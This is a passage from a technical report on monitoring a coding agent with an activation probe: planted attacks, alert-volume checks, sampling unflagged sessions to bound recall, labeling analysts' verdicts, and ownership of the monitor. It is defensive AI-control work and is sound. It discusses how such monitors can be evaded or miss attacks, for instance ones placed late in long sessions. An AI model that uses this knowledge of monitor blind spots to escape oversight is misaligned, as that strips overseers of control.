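Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on long inputs cost more than ten times as much as their alternative, for similar results. A cheaper first step is to place the same staged attack after 5,000, 50,000 and 150,000 tokens of ordinary work and compare the scores. If the score falls when the attack comes later in the session, the company has a reason to pay for longer training data or change the probe's design.

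### Routine checks in live use

There is little published evidence on how well monitoring works after release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on machine-learning systems of all kinds. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production. OpenAI lists three ways to evaluate its internal monitoring: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The coding-agent company can do much the same on a smaller scale.

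**Planted sessions** test the whole path from the probe to the SIEM. The company might run five staged attacks a day, with fake passwords and an outside address that it controls. If the monitor normally catches 80% of such attacks, the chance of missing all five by bad luck is very small:

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

Five missed planted alerts in a day almost certainly mean that something is broken. Reviewing five planted alerts at 15 minutes each would take more than an hour of the SOC's three-hour budget, so software should confirm that they arrived and close most of them, leaving perhaps one a week for an analyst who doesn't know that it is a test.

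An unusual rise or fall in the number of alerts can reveal a fault in the monitor. With an average of 57 alerts a day, chance alone would produce between about 42 and 72 on most days, and clustering widens that range. Analysts will soon complain about a rise, but they can easily mistake a fall for a drop in threats. The company should also track the scores of all 10,000 daily sessions, since the median may shift before the number of alerts does.

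Security teams need to track **missing data** separately each day, including the number of activations the monitor dropped and the share of sessions it scored completely. If alerts fall on a day when many activations were lost, the cause is probably technical.

None of these checks can make a monitor safe to rely on alone, because attackers can find ways to evade it. The company still needs to limit the agent's permissions, require approval for sensitive actions and keep its ordinary security logs.

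### How many unflagged sessions to read

Planted attacks measure recall only for the attacks someone thought to stage. To look for other misses, the company can read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Let *q* be the share of unflagged sessions that are harmful. The chance of finding no harm in *n* of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the analysts find none, they can be 95% confident that *q* is below the value at which this chance equals 5%:

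(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / q

On an average day, analysts confirm 0.9 harmful sessions among the alerts, and 9,943 sessions go unflagged. To show that recall is at least 50%, the company has to show that the monitor misses no more than 0.9 a day, or about one unflagged session in 11,000. Higher targets need much larger samples:

| Recall to demonstrate | Misses allowed | Highest value of *q* | Sessions to read, with no harm found |
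|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 a day | 1 in 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 80% | 0.225 a day | 1 in 44,000 | 133,000 |
| 90% | 0.1 a day | 1 in 99,000 | 298,000 |

An unflagged session has no marked passage, so an analyst has to read all of it, which takes about an hour. At that rate, one analyst would need about 18 years to read the smallest sample in the table. A larger sample might still be inconclusive. If true recall is 90%, then 133,000 unflagged sessions contain 1.3 harmful ones on average, so the chance of finding none is only about 26%.

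A smaller sample of 20 sessions a week provides almost no information about recall. After a year without finding harm, the company could conclude only that *q* is below about 0.29%. That limit would still allow up to 29 missed sessions a day, or recall as low as 3%. The sample is still worth reading because it can reveal faults such as missing logs.

A language model can read far more sessions than a person can. For 33,000 sessions, it would process about 660 million tokens, a little over three days of the agent's traffic. If it wrongly flagged 0.09% of them, the highest rate for the text classifiers on ordinary coding sessions, a person would have to check about 30 sessions. It will also miss some harmful sessions. If it catches a share *k* of them, the sample has to grow to 3 / (q × k), or about 37,000 sessions when *k* is 90%. The company should measure *k* on staged attacks that the probe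 missed, because the language model and the probe may fail on the same difficult cases.

The other way to save effort is to sample where harm is more likely. At the rates assumed for triage, about 100 unflagged sessions a day contain a sensitive action, and the monitor catches 0.45 harmful sessions a day that contain one. To show a recall of at least 50% for this group, the company can allow 0.45 misses among 100 sessions:

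n ≈ 3 / 0.0045 ≈ 667

That is about a week's worth of such sessions, or one-fiftieth of the sample needed across all traffic. An analyst can also start from the sensitive action instead of reading everything. The result does not cover attacks that involve no sensitive action.

### Turning analysts' verdicts into labels

Each closed alert can become training data, but the analyst's verdict is not always the right label. Suppose an analyst closes an alert as permitted security work after finding a ticket for a penetration test. The probe has no access to the ticket, so labeling the session harmless would train it to miss real attacks that look the same. It is safer to leave such sessions out of the training data and have the second-stage reviewer check the ticket. An injection that the agent ignored should still be a positive example for a probe that detects exposure to injections.

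Analysts' verdicts cover only sessions that the monitor flagged. A probe retrained on these alone would learn from its false alarms but not from its misses, so its recall could fall while its precision improved. The company should add planted attacks, harmful sessions that other rules found, and random unflagged sessions to the training data.

Some verdicts should be kept out of training and used only for testing. All sessions from the same project should go into the same set, either training or test, or the probe can score well on the test by recognizing the project. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations together for their tests.

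At 57 alerts a day, a company collects about 21,000 verdicts a year, only about 330 of them for real attacks. The Iris probe was still improving at about a million labelled chunks. With 10,000 chunks, its design did about as well as the simpler one without a memory. A company that starts with its own verdicts can therefore begin with the simpler design.

### Who owns the monitor

Naveed and colleagues point out that monitoring depends not only on accurate detection but also on clear responsibilities, suitable escalation procedures and the organisation's ability to act on what it detects. These organisational needs are easy to neglect when machine-learning staff train a probe and the SOC answers its alerts. The machine-learning team may consider its work finished after a good test result, while the SOC has no reason to investigate when few alerts arrive, which leaves nobody responsible for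 attacks the monitor misses.

One named person in the SOC should own the monitor, as with any other detection rule, because the SOC deals with both its false alarms and its misses. The owner sets the threshold so that analysts can handle the volume of alerts, records how much each increase lowers recall, and decides whether a new version goes live. The owner should not also be responsible for the agent service, because the monitor is sometimes meant to interrupt it.

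The machine-learning team trains the probe, runs the release tests and provides someone on call for faults. The engineers who run the serving engine have to warn the owner before they change the model, template or engine. People forget to do this, so the company should make the monitor's tests a required step in the model's release process.

Someone outside the team that trained the probe should write the staged attacks, because the people who built the training data are likely to write attacks that resemble it.
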